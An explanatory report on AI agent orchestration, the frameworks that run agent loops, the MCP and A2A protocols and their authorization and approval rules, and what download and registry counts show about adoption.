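# AI agent orchestration and standard agent protocols in industry: adoption, efficiency claims and oversight

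## How one model directs other agents and tools

AI agent orchestration is the practice of dividing work among AI models and ordinary programs and controlling the order in which they act. An agent is an AI model that works in a loop, choosing actions and carrying them out through tools until a task is complete. A tool is a function that an agent can call to read or change something outside the model, such as a database query or a function that sends email. A tool that changes something, such as the email function, is also an action tool. The orchestrator is the agent or program that splits a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. A subagent is an agent that receives one of those parts.

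Companies now connect agents and tools through protocols, which are published standards for the messages that programs exchange. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 for communication between an AI application and its tools. Google followed in April 2025 with Agent2Agent (A2A), for communication between agents. *Building effective agents*, Anthropic's December 2024 guide for developers, lists customer support and programming as the two most promising uses of agents.

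### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. To make it act, a developer gives it a list of tools with descriptions, and the model can then write a request in a set format: the name of a function and the values to pass to it. A surrounding program picks up the request, runs the function and adds the result to the model's next input. In OpenAI's *Running agents*, a guide to that company's software for building agents, a single run goes like this:

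1. The program sends the model its instructions and the conversation so far.
2. The program inspects the model's output.
3. If the output contains tool calls, the program executes them and returns to step 1.
4. If the model has handed the work to another agent, the program switches to that agent and returns to step 1.
5. If the output is a final answer and no tool call remains, the run ends.

Suppose a customer asks an online shop for a refund on a broken kettle. On the first pass, the model outputs a request for the order record, and the program fetches it. On the second, with the record now in its input, the model outputs a request for the returns policy. On the third, it outputs a request to refund the purchase price, and on the fourth, it writes a reply to the customer. No developer specified this sequence in advance, and if the record had shown that the purchase was three years old,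 the model might have written the reply without requesting a refund.

Only the surrounding program accesses the shop's payment system, so a developer can have it check a spending limit, log the model's request or ask a member of staff before carrying the request out. OpenAI treats a request for human approval as a pause in the run, which later resumes from the same saved point.

The loop also needs a way to stop if the model never reaches a final answer, usually a cap on the number of passes. Anthropic warns that agents cost more than simpler designs and that their errors can compound. Errors can compound because each pass builds on the results of earlier ones. In the kettle example, if the program fetches the wrong order, the refund can go to the wrong person even if every later step is correct.

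### Who decides the next step

Developers can arrange this machinery in several ways, and the main difference between them is who chooses what happens next.

In a fixed workflow, the developer chooses the steps and their order in advance and writes them in ordinary program code, and a model works only inside individual steps. Microsoft gives the example of a document that someone must draft, review, revise and approve in that order every time. Anthropic describes a simpler chain in which one model call writes an outline, a check confirms that it meets certain criteria, and another call writes the text.

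A single agent with many tools uses only the loop described above. The model picks every step, including when to stop. This design suits tasks where nobody can predict how many steps there will be. It is the most flexible and least predictable of the designs Microsoft compares.

In an orchestrator-subagent design, a central model decides how to divide a task and assigns each part to a subagent, which runs its own loop and reports back. A typical use is changing a large piece of software, where the number of files to edit depends on the request. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* distinguishes this design from a handoff. A manager agent that calls a specialist as a tool still writes the final reply, whereas in a handoff the specialist takes control of the conversation. For example, a shop's triage agent no longer controls what a refund agent does after handing a customer over to it.

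Agents can also work together as peers. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes an experimental version of this in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Ordinary subagents in Claude Code report to one parent and cannot message each other. In an agent team, a lead agent sets up the group, but the members message each other directly and claim the next open task from a shared list when they finish one. Members cannot create teams of their own. Each starts with the lead's permission settings, so if the lead runs without permission checks, the members start without them too. Every member is a separate instance of the model, so a larger team uses more tokens, the units of text by which providers price their models.

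Peers may also belong to different companies, and A2A is designed for that case. An agent publishes an agent card, a machine-readable description of what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents read the card and send the agent tasks. In *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now hosts the protocol, cites Huawei, whose phone assistant Celia passes long-running tasks to agents inside other companies' apps. Celia determines what to ask for, while the app's developer and that developer's model determine how the app's agent does it.

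| Arrangement | Who decides the next step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | The developer, in advance | A document that must pass review and approval in order |
| One agent with many tools | The model, on each pass through the loop | An open-ended customer query |
| Orchestrator with subagents | The orchestrator's model divides the work; each subagent's model decides within its part | A software change across many files |
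| Peers | Each agent's model, through messages or a shared task list | A phone assistant passing a task to an app's agent |

According to Microsoft, most systems in production mix these designs. *ADK for Go 2.0* (Klopfenstein and Maddula, 2026), Google's announcement of a new version of its agent software, gives a small example in which a model classifies each incoming message as a question, statement or exclamation, and fixed code sends it to the matching handler. The developer has settled everything else. Vendors also use labels loosely. Anthropic lists the orchestrator design under "workflows", although a model decides what the subtasks are, and Microsoft lets developers wrap a fixed workflow so that other programs see an ordinary agent. A buyer therefore learns little from the label "agentic" about how much a model decides inside a product.

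Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all sell the use of AI models, but they advise developers to keep agent systems simple. Microsoft tells developers to write an ordinary function wherever one can do the job. OpenAI advises starting with one agent, because splitting the work too early creates more prompts, more records to read and more points that need approval, without necessarily improving the result. Anthropic found that the most successful of the dozens of teams it had worked with used simple patterns and no complex framework. These recommendations are not measurements, but advice to use fewer model calls runs against the companies' commercial interest, which is a reason to take it seriously.

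### Model, framework and protocol

Discussions of agents often confuse the model, the orchestration framework and the protocol. The model generates text, including requests to use tools. The orchestration framework is a software library or platform for building agents and controlling the order of their work. It calls the model in a loop and executes the model's requests. The protocol specifies the format of messages between programs, but not which messages to send.

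Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers a hosting platform called Amazon Bedrock AgentCore that lets customers choose an agent's framework, model and protocol separately. According to AWS's *Overview* of the platform, customers can run agents built with LangGraph, Google's kit or OpenAI's kit. They can pair any of those with models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta or Mistral, and connect the agents over MCP or A2A. A company could replace the model in its refund agent without changing the framework or protocol.

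The separation matters most when something goes wrong. If the kettle refund goes to a stranger, the model may have copied the wrong order number, the framework may have restored the wrong customer's saved conversation, or the payment tool may have accepted a request it should have refused. A standard message format would not have prevented any of these faults, and each needs a different repair, often by a different company.

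Five frameworks and platforms come up most often:

- LangGraph, from the company LangChain, lets developers combine hand-written steps and model-driven steps in one graph, a map of steps and the routes between them. It has reached a stable version 1.0, and LangChain's *LangGraph overview* lists Klarna, Uber and J.P. Morgan among its users.
- The OpenAI Agents SDK (software development kit) runs the loop inside the customer's own application. The customer keeps charge of the tools, the stored data and the approval decisions. OpenAI also offers a hosted alternative, the Agents API, in which OpenAI runs the loop and saves the agent's progress.
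- Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) moved to version 2.0 during 2026, for the programming languages Python in May, Go in June and TypeScript in August. Google's *Welcome to ADK 2.0* describes the main change as a move from a hierarchy of agents to a graph.
- Microsoft Agent Framework replaces two earlier Microsoft projects, Semantic Kernel and AutoGen. Version 1.0 came out on 3 April 2026 with support for both MCP and A2A, according to rajesh-yadav (2026), in *The Future of Agentic AI*, a post on Microsoft's developer blog.
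- Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is mainly a place to run agents built with other frameworks, though it has a managed loop of its own. AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* for November 2026 list delegation to subagents among that loop's built-in tools.

Chase (2025), in *Agent Frameworks, Runtimes, and Harnesses*, proposed the name "framework" for libraries that help developers write agents, "runtime" for systems that keep agents running, and "harness" for packages that come with ready-made prompts and tools. Chase, who writes for LangChain, conceded that "the lines are blurry" and that LangGraph fits two of the three categories.

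A framework mostly supplies routine functions that a bare loop lacks. It saves the state of a run, meaning the conversation and the results so far, so that the work does not have to start over after a crash. It passes that state along when one agent hands off to another, and it retries steps that fail. The default setting that Klopfenstein and Maddula describe allows five attempts, with a delay that starts at one second and doubles each time up to a minute. Retrying is harmless for a tool that only reads, but it needs care for a tool that takes actions, because a payment may go through and only the confirmation get lost, and a second attempt then pays twice.

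The framework can also pause a workflow for human approval. In an example from Klopfenstein and Maddula, a workflow stops at a $200 refund until a person answers yes or no. The pause can outlast a restart of the software because the framework can rebuild the run from its saved history.

Frameworks also record traces, the sequences of an agent's messages, tool calls and results. Engineers read them to find out, for example, why money went to the wrong customer. Anthropic objects that frameworks add layers that can hide the actual prompts and responses, and that customers often make errors because they misunderstand how the framework works underneath. A product can record detailed traces and still have this problem, because a trace helps only someone who understands what the framework added to the prompt before the model received it. Who stores the saved state also matters. With OpenAI's SDK,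 the customer can keep it in its own storage, whereas with the hosted Agents API, OpenAI saves the session.

### Why a shared protocol is attractive

A company with 10 AI applications and 50 internal systems, such as a customer database, a calendar and a payroll program, would need 10 × 50 = 500 connectors if every application used every system and each pair needed its own connector. With a common standard, each application and each system implements the standard once, which makes 10 + 50 = 60 implementations. Adding an eleventh application would require 50 new connectors without the standard, but only one new implementation with it. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* (2025) gives this "M×N problem" as the origin of MCP. A system implements MCP through an MCP server, a program that offers one or more tools to AI applications.

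The same reasoning applies to agents that call each other. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, and the Agentic AI Foundation reports that before A2A, engineers in finance and supply chains were writing custom code for each pair.

The saving depends on the assumption that every application connects to every system. If each of the 10 applications needs only six systems, direct connection takes 60 connectors, the same as the number of implementations needed for a standard that covers all 50 systems. A company with one application would write 50 connectors without the standard or 51 implementations with it. But few companies would have to write all of the implementations themselves. Anthropic points out that a supplier such as Notion or Asana can build one MCP server for every compatible assistant, so its customers don't have to build anything. This probably matters more to a small company than reducing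 the total number of connectors.

The calculation also counts only connectors, which leaves out much of the work, such as setting permissions. The 10 applications and 50 systems still form 500 pairs, and for each pair in use, somebody has to decide whether the application may read the data and whether it may change anything. Microsoft requires customers who connect its framework to outside systems to arrange the permissions, boundaries and approvals themselves, and to check where the data goes.

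Testing does not shrink in proportion either, because a model can still misuse a tool that works technically. While building a programming agent, Anthropic found that its model made mistakes with a tool that accepted shortened file paths. The mistakes stopped once the tool always required the full path. Anthropic's engineers spent more time on the tools than on the main prompt. A different model may make different mistakes, so a server that works well with one application needs to be tested again with the next.

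Companies also have to maintain these systems as protocols and frameworks change. Older protocol versions can stay in use after new ones are released. In November 2026, AWS added support for the 28 July 2026 version of MCP to AgentCore while continuing to serve programs that use earlier versions. Framework changes can also affect supervision. Google warns developers who move to ADK 2.0 in Python that the new engine silently ignores some older custom code, including code they may have added to monitor their agents. A tool that catches errors too broadly can also stop the framework from pausing for a person's input. A company could therefore lose a log or an approval step when it upgrades, with no error message and its agents appearing to work normally.

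Given these omitted costs, evidence is needed on three questions. The first is how much companies use such systems in their daily work, which the number of available connectors does not show. The second is what the systems save after subtracting the costs of tokens, permissions, testing and upkeep. The third is who can see what an agent is doing and stop it, when different companies may supply the model, run the loop and own the agent that carries out the task.

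## What the two main protocols specify, step by step

People's ability to see what an agent is doing and stop it depends partly on the messages that MCP and A2A define. The specifications set out what software must do to comply with each standard, but they don't show how many products comply or which optional parts a company has switched on.

Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), the overview of the November 2025 version, follows an internet engineering convention of using capitalised words to show how binding each provision is. MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD a recommendation that developers may set aside for good reason, and MAY an option. The words have these meanings "when, and only when, they appear in all capitals", so a lower-case "must" has its ordinary English meaning.

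In this invented example, a furniture retailer has received invoice 4471 for 40 office chairs at $150 each, or $6,000. The warehouse counted only 36 chairs, so $600 is in dispute. An accounts clerk asks the company's orchestrator to resolve the dispute. The orchestrator reads the ledger through one MCP server, requests a delivery record from the supplier's agent over A2A, and emails the supplier through a second MCP server.

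### Listing and calling tools over MCP

An MCP exchange takes place between a server and a client, which is the part of an AI application that handles the protocol's messages. In Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, the exchange runs like this:

1. The client sends each server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a list of its tools.
2. The application adds the list to the model's input.
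3. The model selects a tool and supplies the values it needs.
4. The client sends the server a `tools/call` request containing those values.
5. The server runs the tool and returns the result, which the application adds to the model's next input.

Each entry in the list has a name, a plain-language description and an input schema, which defines the values the tool accepts. The ledger server might list `get_invoice`, described as "Returns an invoice and the matching purchase order", with a schema that requires an invoice number. The server can also add annotations to an entry, which are labels such as "read-only" or "destructive".

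The list can vary with the caller's permissions. If the ledger server also offers `post_credit`, a tool that changes the books, it can leave it off the list for an application with read-only access. The model then has no description of that tool.

Once the model has selected `get_invoice`, the client sends a request like this one:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer ACCESS-TOKEN
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
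Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: get_invoice

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "get_invoice",
   "arguments": {"invoice_number": "4471"},
   "_meta": {
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {"elicitation": {}}}}}
```

The lines above the gap are headers, which programs along the way can read without opening the body below.

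| Part of the request | What it does |
|---|---|
| `Authorization` | Presents the access token that entitles the application to use the ledger |
| `Mcp-Method`, `Mcp-Name` | Repeat the operation and the tool's name outside the body |
| `id` | Lets the client match the reply to the request |
| `arguments` | Holds the values that the model chose |
| `_meta` | Gives the protocol version and the client's abilities; "elicitation" means it can put a question to the user |

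The model supplied only the tool's name and the invoice number. The application added everything else.

The server returns the invoice as text, structured data or both. If invoice 4471 does not exist, the server returns an explanation in a result marked as an error, and the client SHOULD pass this to the model so it can try another number. A request for an unknown tool produces a different kind of error, which models are less likely to be able to fix.

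### What changed on 28 July 2026

Under the November 2025 version, the client and server had to exchange greetings, called a handshake, before the client could call a tool. The server could then issue a session ID for the client to repeat in every later request, though the Agentic AI Foundation points out that developers could choose whether to use session IDs. Sessions were awkward for large services. If the retailer ran three copies of its ledger server to share the traffic, it had to either send each client back to the copy that held its session or give all three copies a shared store of sessions.

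The July version removed both the handshake and the session. According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), every request must now contain everything a server needs to process it, so the sample request repeats the protocol version and the client's abilities. Any copy of the ledger server can answer it. A client can still ask for a server's abilities in advance with a separate call.

Many tasks still need some memory between calls. Suppose the mail server has one tool that creates a draft and another that sends it. The first tool returns an identifier, such as `draft_82`, and the model passes it to the second. In the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, the maintainers argue that this works better than hidden session data because the model can see the identifier and carry it between tools. But the model can copy the wrong identifier. The specification advises servers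 to check on every call that the caller is allowed to use the identifier. This check would stop the clerk's agent from sending a colleague's draft, but not from sending the wrong one of the clerk's own drafts.

The headers that repeat the operation and tool name are also new. They are useful to a gateway, a control point where a company can check, log or refuse every call between agents and tools. The retailer's gateway can now recognise a call to `send_email` from the header alone. Servers reject any request whose headers and body don't match, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of the release candidate. Without that rule, a faulty or malicious client could label an email as a ledger query.

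A server's developer can also have selected values copied into headers. If the ledger server did this with the amount in `post_credit`, a gateway could refuse credits above $500 without reading the request body. Developers SHOULD NOT copy passwords or personal data into headers, because every intermediary can see them. A gateway that checks an email's text still has to read the request body.

Tool lists now come with an expiry time and a label showing whether different users may share a stored copy. A value of 300,000 milliseconds means the client can reuse the list for five minutes. If the ledger server's developer rewrites a description during that time, the model may choose tools based on the old text until the list expires, unless the client has subscribed to change notices and the server sends one. Servers SHOULD also keep the tools in the same order, because model providers can reuse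 earlier processing when the start of a prompt has not changed.

The July version also changed how a server asks the user a question in the middle of a call. Suppose the mail server requires confirmation for any message to an outside address. It answers the `send_email` call with an `input_required` result, which contains the question. The application shows the clerk the question, and the client then repeats the original call with the answer attached. Previously the server had to hold a connection open while it waited. A server may now ask only while it is processing a request from the client, so each question relates to something the user or the agent started. In the release announcement, Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, welcomed the change as a way to have users confirm the cost of a new project or approve a query that would delete data.

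The repeated call contains an answer but no proof of who gave it. If the retailer's application automatically accepted every such question, the mail server would receive the same message as if the clerk had read the draft and agreed.

A broken connection can also lead to repeated requests. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) states that a broken response stream loses the request in progress, and that the client has to issue it again under a new ID. Reissuing a `send_email` request could send the same email twice, because the mail server can't tell from the new ID that the request is a duplicate. One way to prevent this is to give each draft an identifier so that the server can refuse to send `draft_82` twice, but the server's developer has to build that in.

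An optional extension called Tasks now covers long-running work, and it works only if both client and server support it. If a search of the ledger archive takes an hour, the server can answer the call with a task ID, which the client uses to check progress, supply further input or cancel. The server decides which calls to handle this way. The maintainers removed an operation that listed all tasks, because without sessions they saw no safe way to limit the list to the caller's own tasks. An application that loses a task ID therefore cannot look it up through the extension, and cannot cancel the task without it.

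Finally, the maintainers committed to waiting at least twelve months between deprecating a feature (marking it for removal) and removing it, so features deprecated in July 2026 will keep working until at least July 2027. They gave less warning before removing sessions. They fixed the release candidate on 21 May and published the final version ten weeks later, though they wrote that they did not intend breaking changes to be the norm.

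### Asking the supplier's agent over A2A

The ledger confirms that the retailer ordered 40 chairs, but only the supplier knows what its driver recorded on delivery. The orchestrator could get that record through A2A 1.0 as follows:

1. It fetches the supplier's agent card from a standard location on the supplier's website.
2. It checks the card's signature, if there is one.
3. It sends a message asking for the delivery record for invoice 4471.
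4. The supplier's agent opens a task and returns its ID.
5. The orchestrator follows the task's state until the work ends, and then collects the result.

The card gives the agent's address, the form of authentication the agent requires, and its abilities, which are described as "skills". Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference to the protocol's data types, calls a skill "largely a descriptive concept" for behaviour at which the agent is likely to succeed. A skill named "find delivery records" is therefore the supplier's description of its agent and doesn't guarantee that the agent can find them.

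Signing a card is optional. To sign one, the publisher puts the card's contents into a standard layout, so that identical cards always produce identical data, and then computes a signature with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can detect later changes. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a blog post from the gateway vendor API7, explains that a signature can also help show that the card came from a recognised signer. The retailer still has to decide whose signatures to recognise, and a valid signature doesn't show that the supplier's delivery records are accurate.

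Bhagwat (2026), in *What is the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol?*, counts eight states that a task can be in:

| State | What it would mean for the delivery record |
|---|---|
| Submitted | The supplier's agent has accepted the request |
| Working | The agent is looking for the record |
| Input required | It needs something more, such as a purchase order number |
| Authentication required | It needs further proof that the retailer may see the record |
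| Completed | It has finished the task |
| Failed | It tried and could not finish |
| Canceled | Someone stopped the task |
| Rejected | The agent declined to take the task on |

A finished task can contain one or more artifacts, A2A's term for the output of the work. The Agentic AI Foundation distinguishes artifacts from messages, which are the conversation about the work. The supplier's agent might send a message asking which delivery date is meant, then return an artifact containing a scan of the signed delivery note and the figure 36 as structured data.

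The retailer cannot see how the agent arrived at that figure. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes this a design principle, which it calls "opaque execution". Agents work together using the abilities they declare and the information they exchange, without sharing their "internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". The supplier can therefore keep its warehouse system private and replace its model without telling its customers.

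The retailer's orchestrator can therefore cancel the task but cannot inspect or veto individual steps. If the artifact contains only the number 40, the retailer cannot tell whether the agent read the quantity from a signed delivery note or copied it from the original order. To check, the retailer would have to ask for the note.

This opacity is in practice a difference of degree between A2A and MCP, although the Agentic AI Foundation treats it as the whole difference. An MCP client has access to a description of every tool and the values in every call, but not to the code behind the tool. A developer could put another AI agent behind `get_invoice`, and the messages would look the same.

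### How MCP acquired its authorization rules

MCP's first version had no rules for authentication (establishing who is calling) or authorization (establishing what the caller may do). Every version since has added or changed such rules.

| Version | Main change to authorization |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | None in the core specification |
| 26 March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
| 18 June 2025 | Access tokens for one named server |
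| 25 November 2025 | Requests for extra permissions as the need arises |
| 28 July 2026 | Checks on which authorization server sent a reply |

The Model Context Protocol (2024) base protocol overview stated that authentication and authorization were "not currently part of the core MCP specification", so a developer who put the retailer's ledger online that winter would have had to design the login themselves.

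The second version adopted OAuth, a widely used set of standards that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. An authorization server issues the program an access token, a string of characters that the program presents with each request. A resource server, which holds the data, accepts the token. In the worked example in the March 2025 authorization text (Model Context Protocol, 2025), one MCP server both issued and accepted tokens, although developers could separate the two roles.

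In June 2025 the maintainers classified MCP servers as resource servers, so the ledger server could leave logins to the retailer's existing identity system and tell clients where to find it. Clients also had to name the server for which they wanted a token, to keep malicious servers from obtaining tokens, according to that version's list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Suppose the mail server is malicious and directs the client to the authorization server that protects the ledger. If the client didn't have to name a server, it might obtain a token that works on the ledger and hand it to the mail server. Because the client names the mail server, the token is valid only there, and the ledger server has to refuse it.

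Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) lists staged consent among the additions to the November version. OAuth divides access into scopes, which are named permissions such as `ledger:read`. An application could start with `ledger:read` and request `ledger:write` only when the agent first needed to post a credit.

The July 2026 version of MCP addresses a risk to clients that use many authorization servers, which is common in MCP. An attacker who controls one server can trick a client into sending it a login code issued by an honest server. Clients must now record which authorization server they are using and compare it with the sender named in the reply. Servers are advised but not required to name themselves, so if a server omits its name and has not announced that it would include it, the client proceeds without this check. The maintainers expect to make the name compulsory in a future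 version.

They also deprecated Dynamic Client Registration, in which an application registers itself with each authorization server it connects to. Its replacement uses a web address as the application's ID, and the authorization server fetches the application's description from that address.

In Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), these pieces fit together in the following order:

1. The client contacts the ledger server without an access token. The server refuses, and tells the client where to find the name of its authorization server.
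2. The client identifies itself to that authorization server.
3. The application opens a browser window, where the clerk logs in and approves the requested scopes.
4. The authorization server returns a one-time code. The client checks the sender's name and exchanges the code for an access token that is valid only for the ledger server.
5. The client presents the token with every request, and the ledger server verifies it each time.

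If the agent later tries to post a credit with a token that covers only reading, the server SHOULD refuse and name the missing scope. The client can then ask the clerk to grant it.

Authorization is optional in MCP, but many of these rules are binding on servers that adopt them. A server that runs on the same machine as the application is supposed to take its credentials from the machine's settings instead of using this procedure.

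Under the July version of the MCP specification, servers MUST verify that an access token was meant for them, check all tool inputs and apply access controls. Mohiuddin writes in an Internet-Draft (a document that anyone may submit to the internet's main standards body) that the specification "does not include normative security requirements", and refers to public reports of the resulting vulnerabilities. That criticism is overstated for the July version as a whole, but it is more accurate for human approval, which the specification does not strictly require.

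Approval in the browser is also broad. After the clerk consents once, the agent can make hundreds of calls within the approved scopes. An administrator may even make that one decision for the clerk. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* describes an extension that lets an administrator authorize a connection once for a whole organisation, and employees inherit access through their existing user groups.

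### What the texts leave to the deployer

The overview page says that "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", where a host is the AI application. Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2024) already contained this sentence, and the maintainers have kept it since. It is not binding, because the "must" is in lower case. The same page says that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and recommends that developers build consent into their applications.

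The page on tools does use capitals, but its wording is that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a call. This is a strong recommendation rather than a requirement, so a retailer with a good reason to let its agent read the ledger overnight with nobody watching could do so and still comply with the specification.

The specification recommends confirmation for "sensitive operations" but doesn't define them, so deployers choose which actions need approval. It also recommends showing the user a tool's inputs before the call. The tool's name alone is a poor guide to whether a call needs approval. An agent could use the same email tool to ask for a copy of the delivery note, which commits the retailer to nothing, or to accept the supplier's count, which gives up $600.

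The specifications also leave open how a user's authority passes along a chain of agents. Suppose the ledger server needs a payment record from the retailer's bank. It MUST NOT forward the clerk's access token. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) explains that forwarding can bypass controls such as rate limits and leave a server unable to tell which client is calling. The ledger server therefore needs a separate token for the bank. If the bank should know that the request began with this clerk, the deployer has to arrange that. The client name in a request does not help, because clients report it themselves and the protocol does not verify it.

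The problem grows when the chain crosses into another company. The 2025 text of the A2A Protocol required the receiving agent to authenticate every request, but left how agents obtain credentials outside its scope. The supplier's agent can therefore verify that a request comes from the retailer, but the two companies have to work out for themselves how to convey that the orchestrator is acting for an accounts clerk, on one invoice, with no power to agree a settlement.

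MCP's guidance on logging is similarly loose. Clients SHOULD "log tool usage for audit purposes", but the recommendation does not specify what a record should contain or how long to keep it. The July version also deprecates MCP's Logging feature, but that feature let servers send diagnostic messages to clients and was never an audit trail. The maintainers advise developers to write such messages to a local error stream instead or to use OpenTelemetry, a common standard for monitoring software.

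The same version fixes the names of the fields for trace identifiers. If the retailer's application attaches an identifier to the clerk's request, and each program passes it on, an engineer can later see the ledger query and everything it set off as one connected record. If one server drops the identifier, the record is no longer fully connected. Identifiers are optional, but they have to follow a set format when they are present. The Model Context Protocol proposal behind the change describes it as documenting a convention that several products already followed. For the supplier's part of the work, A2A gives the retailer a task's ID, states, history and artifacts, but not the tool calls that the supplier's agent made.

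Neither protocol ensures that a tool works as described. An input schema can require an invoice number to be a string, and an output schema can require the amount to be a number, but neither can show that the amount is correct. Annotations don't prove what a tool does either. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026) lists what they describe, which is whether a tool is read-only, whether it is destructive, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether it reaches beyond its local environment. These labels would help in deciding when to ask the clerk, but whoever wrote the tool also wrote the labels. Under the specification, clients MUST treat annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted. The deployer has to decide which servers to trust, and has to notice if the code behind a trusted server's `get_invoice` later changes what it does.

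## What download counts, registries and partner lists show about adoption

MCP and A2A each began inside one company and now belong to the same foundation. Their backers mostly publish counts of downloads, listed servers and supporting organisations as evidence of developer adoption. These counts are large and growing fast, but they mainly measure interest among developers and suppliers. Only a few published figures measure work that agents carried out.

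### From two companies to one foundation

David Soria Parra proposed MCP, an open protocol for connecting AI applications to tools and data, in the summer of 2024. He and a colleague, Justin Spahr-Summers, built it over the next few months, according to *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026). Anthropic announced its release on 25 November 2024 in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024).

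Google released A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. IBM's rival standard, the Agent Communication Protocol, merged into A2A that August. On 9 December 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block launched the Agentic AI Foundation as a fund within the Linux Foundation. Anthropic contributed MCP, Block contributed an agent framework called goose, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to programming agents. A2A, which the Linux Foundation already hosted, moved into the new fund on 17 August 2026.

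The Agentic AI Foundation's launch announcement lists Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in its top membership tier, and IBM, Salesforce, SAP and Shopify in the next (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Most of the 49 founding members sell software or cloud services. By October 2026 the foundation had 305 members, and recent additions included Ant Group, the Royal Bank of Canada and NIST, the US standards agency (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). The foundation's *AAIF Turns One* gives the total as 310.

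The foundation's governing board decides on budgets, investments, recruitment and new projects. Each project keeps control of its technical direction, according to the Model Context Protocol's donation notice. MCP kept the same maintainers, and Soria Parra is still a lead maintainer.

The Agentic AI Foundation argues that neutral hosting protects companies from depending on one vendor's product decisions. This matters particularly for A2A. *Google A2A Protocol in 2026* (2026), a sceptical blog post, says many engineers ask of any new Google product whether it will still exist in three years, and accepts the Linux Foundation's role as a partial answer. But neutral hosting does not ensure that products follow the specification. The foundation lists conformance programmes among its goals for 2027, so membership today is weak evidence of how a company's software behaves.

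The foundation has also not settled the boundary between MCP and A2A. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) described the two as complementary, with separate roles. Seven months later, Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announced that Claude could work with an MCP server "more like it works with another agent", including by delegating work to it. If the furniture retailer reached its supplier's agent over MCP, the exchange would count towards MCP's usage and not A2A's.

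### What the headline numbers count

| Date | Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Over 97 million a month | Downloads of MCP developer kits |
| April 2026 | More than 150 | Organisations that support A2A |
| July 2026 | Close to 500 million a month | Downloads of four MCP kits: TypeScript, Python, Go and C# |
| November 2026 | More than 700 million in 30 days | Downloads of five MCP kits: Python, TypeScript, C#, Rust and Ruby |
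| December 2026 | 78,140 | Listed MCP servers |

A developer kit is a library of ready-made code for building a Model Context Protocol (MCP) client or server. Soria Parra and Delimarsky put total downloads of these kits above 5 billion, with more than 4.5 billion of them in the past year. Monthly downloads rose nearly eightfold between November 2025 and November 2026. Differences in what the counts include could not plausibly explain growth that large, but they make smaller comparisons unreliable. For example, the July count included the Go kit, while the November count left it out and included Rust and Ruby instead. On 28 July, the MCP release announcement gave a figure of "close to half-a-billion", while Anthropic wrote that downloads had recently passed 400 million.

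A download is one request for a copy of a package from a public registry, such as NPM for JavaScript and TypeScript or PyPI for Python. Many of these requests are automated. Suppose the retailer's developers change their ledger server's code 40 times a day, and an automated system reinstalls everything to test each change. Over 22 working days, that makes 880 downloads of the kit for one server, which perhaps a single clerk uses. If the company instead installs from a private copy of the kit, the public registry records one download for the same 880 tests. Once running, the server can answer a million calls without another download.

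Downloads can therefore overstate or understate use, and nobody has published the size of either error for the MCP kits. The bias may also have changed over time. Programming agents often work on temporary virtual machines, each of which may need a fresh installation, so one developer who starts delegating work to agents can generate far more downloads than before. So an eightfold rise in downloads doesn't mean that eight times as many companies or people use MCP.

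Server counts have a different weakness, because publishing a server takes little effort and doesn't require any users. On the day the foundation launched, the MCP project reported 10,000 "active" servers, while the foundation's announcement reported more than 10,000 "published" ones, which is a different claim. A year later, AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* found 78,140 listings, nearly all of them from the official MCP registry, but could obtain install counts for only 24,806. Use of the other 53,334 is unknown, and some may have users, since a server that a company hosts online needs no installation.

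The measurable listings had about 99 million installs in 30 days, and ten of them accounted for 64 million, or 65%. These counts are upper limits on MCP-related installs, because they cover all installs of the package a listing names, and other software may install that package for unrelated reasons. Two of the top ten, `color-space` and `e2e`, are generic packages that together contribute almost 7 million installs. Two Amazon listings just outside the top ten have exactly the same count, 1,289,880, which suggests that both name the same package and that the total includes it twice.

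For A2A, the main published figure is the number of supporting organisations, which grew from more than 50 in April 2025 to more than 150 a year later. The foundation still gave the figure as "over 150" in August 2026. *Google A2A Protocol in 2026* ranks signs of adoption from weakest to strongest. The weakest is a company lending its name, which may mean it has a finished product, a prototype or only a plan. Usable developer kits are a stronger sign, followed by built-in support on major platforms. The strongest is teams keeping the protocol in live use after the first serious problems.

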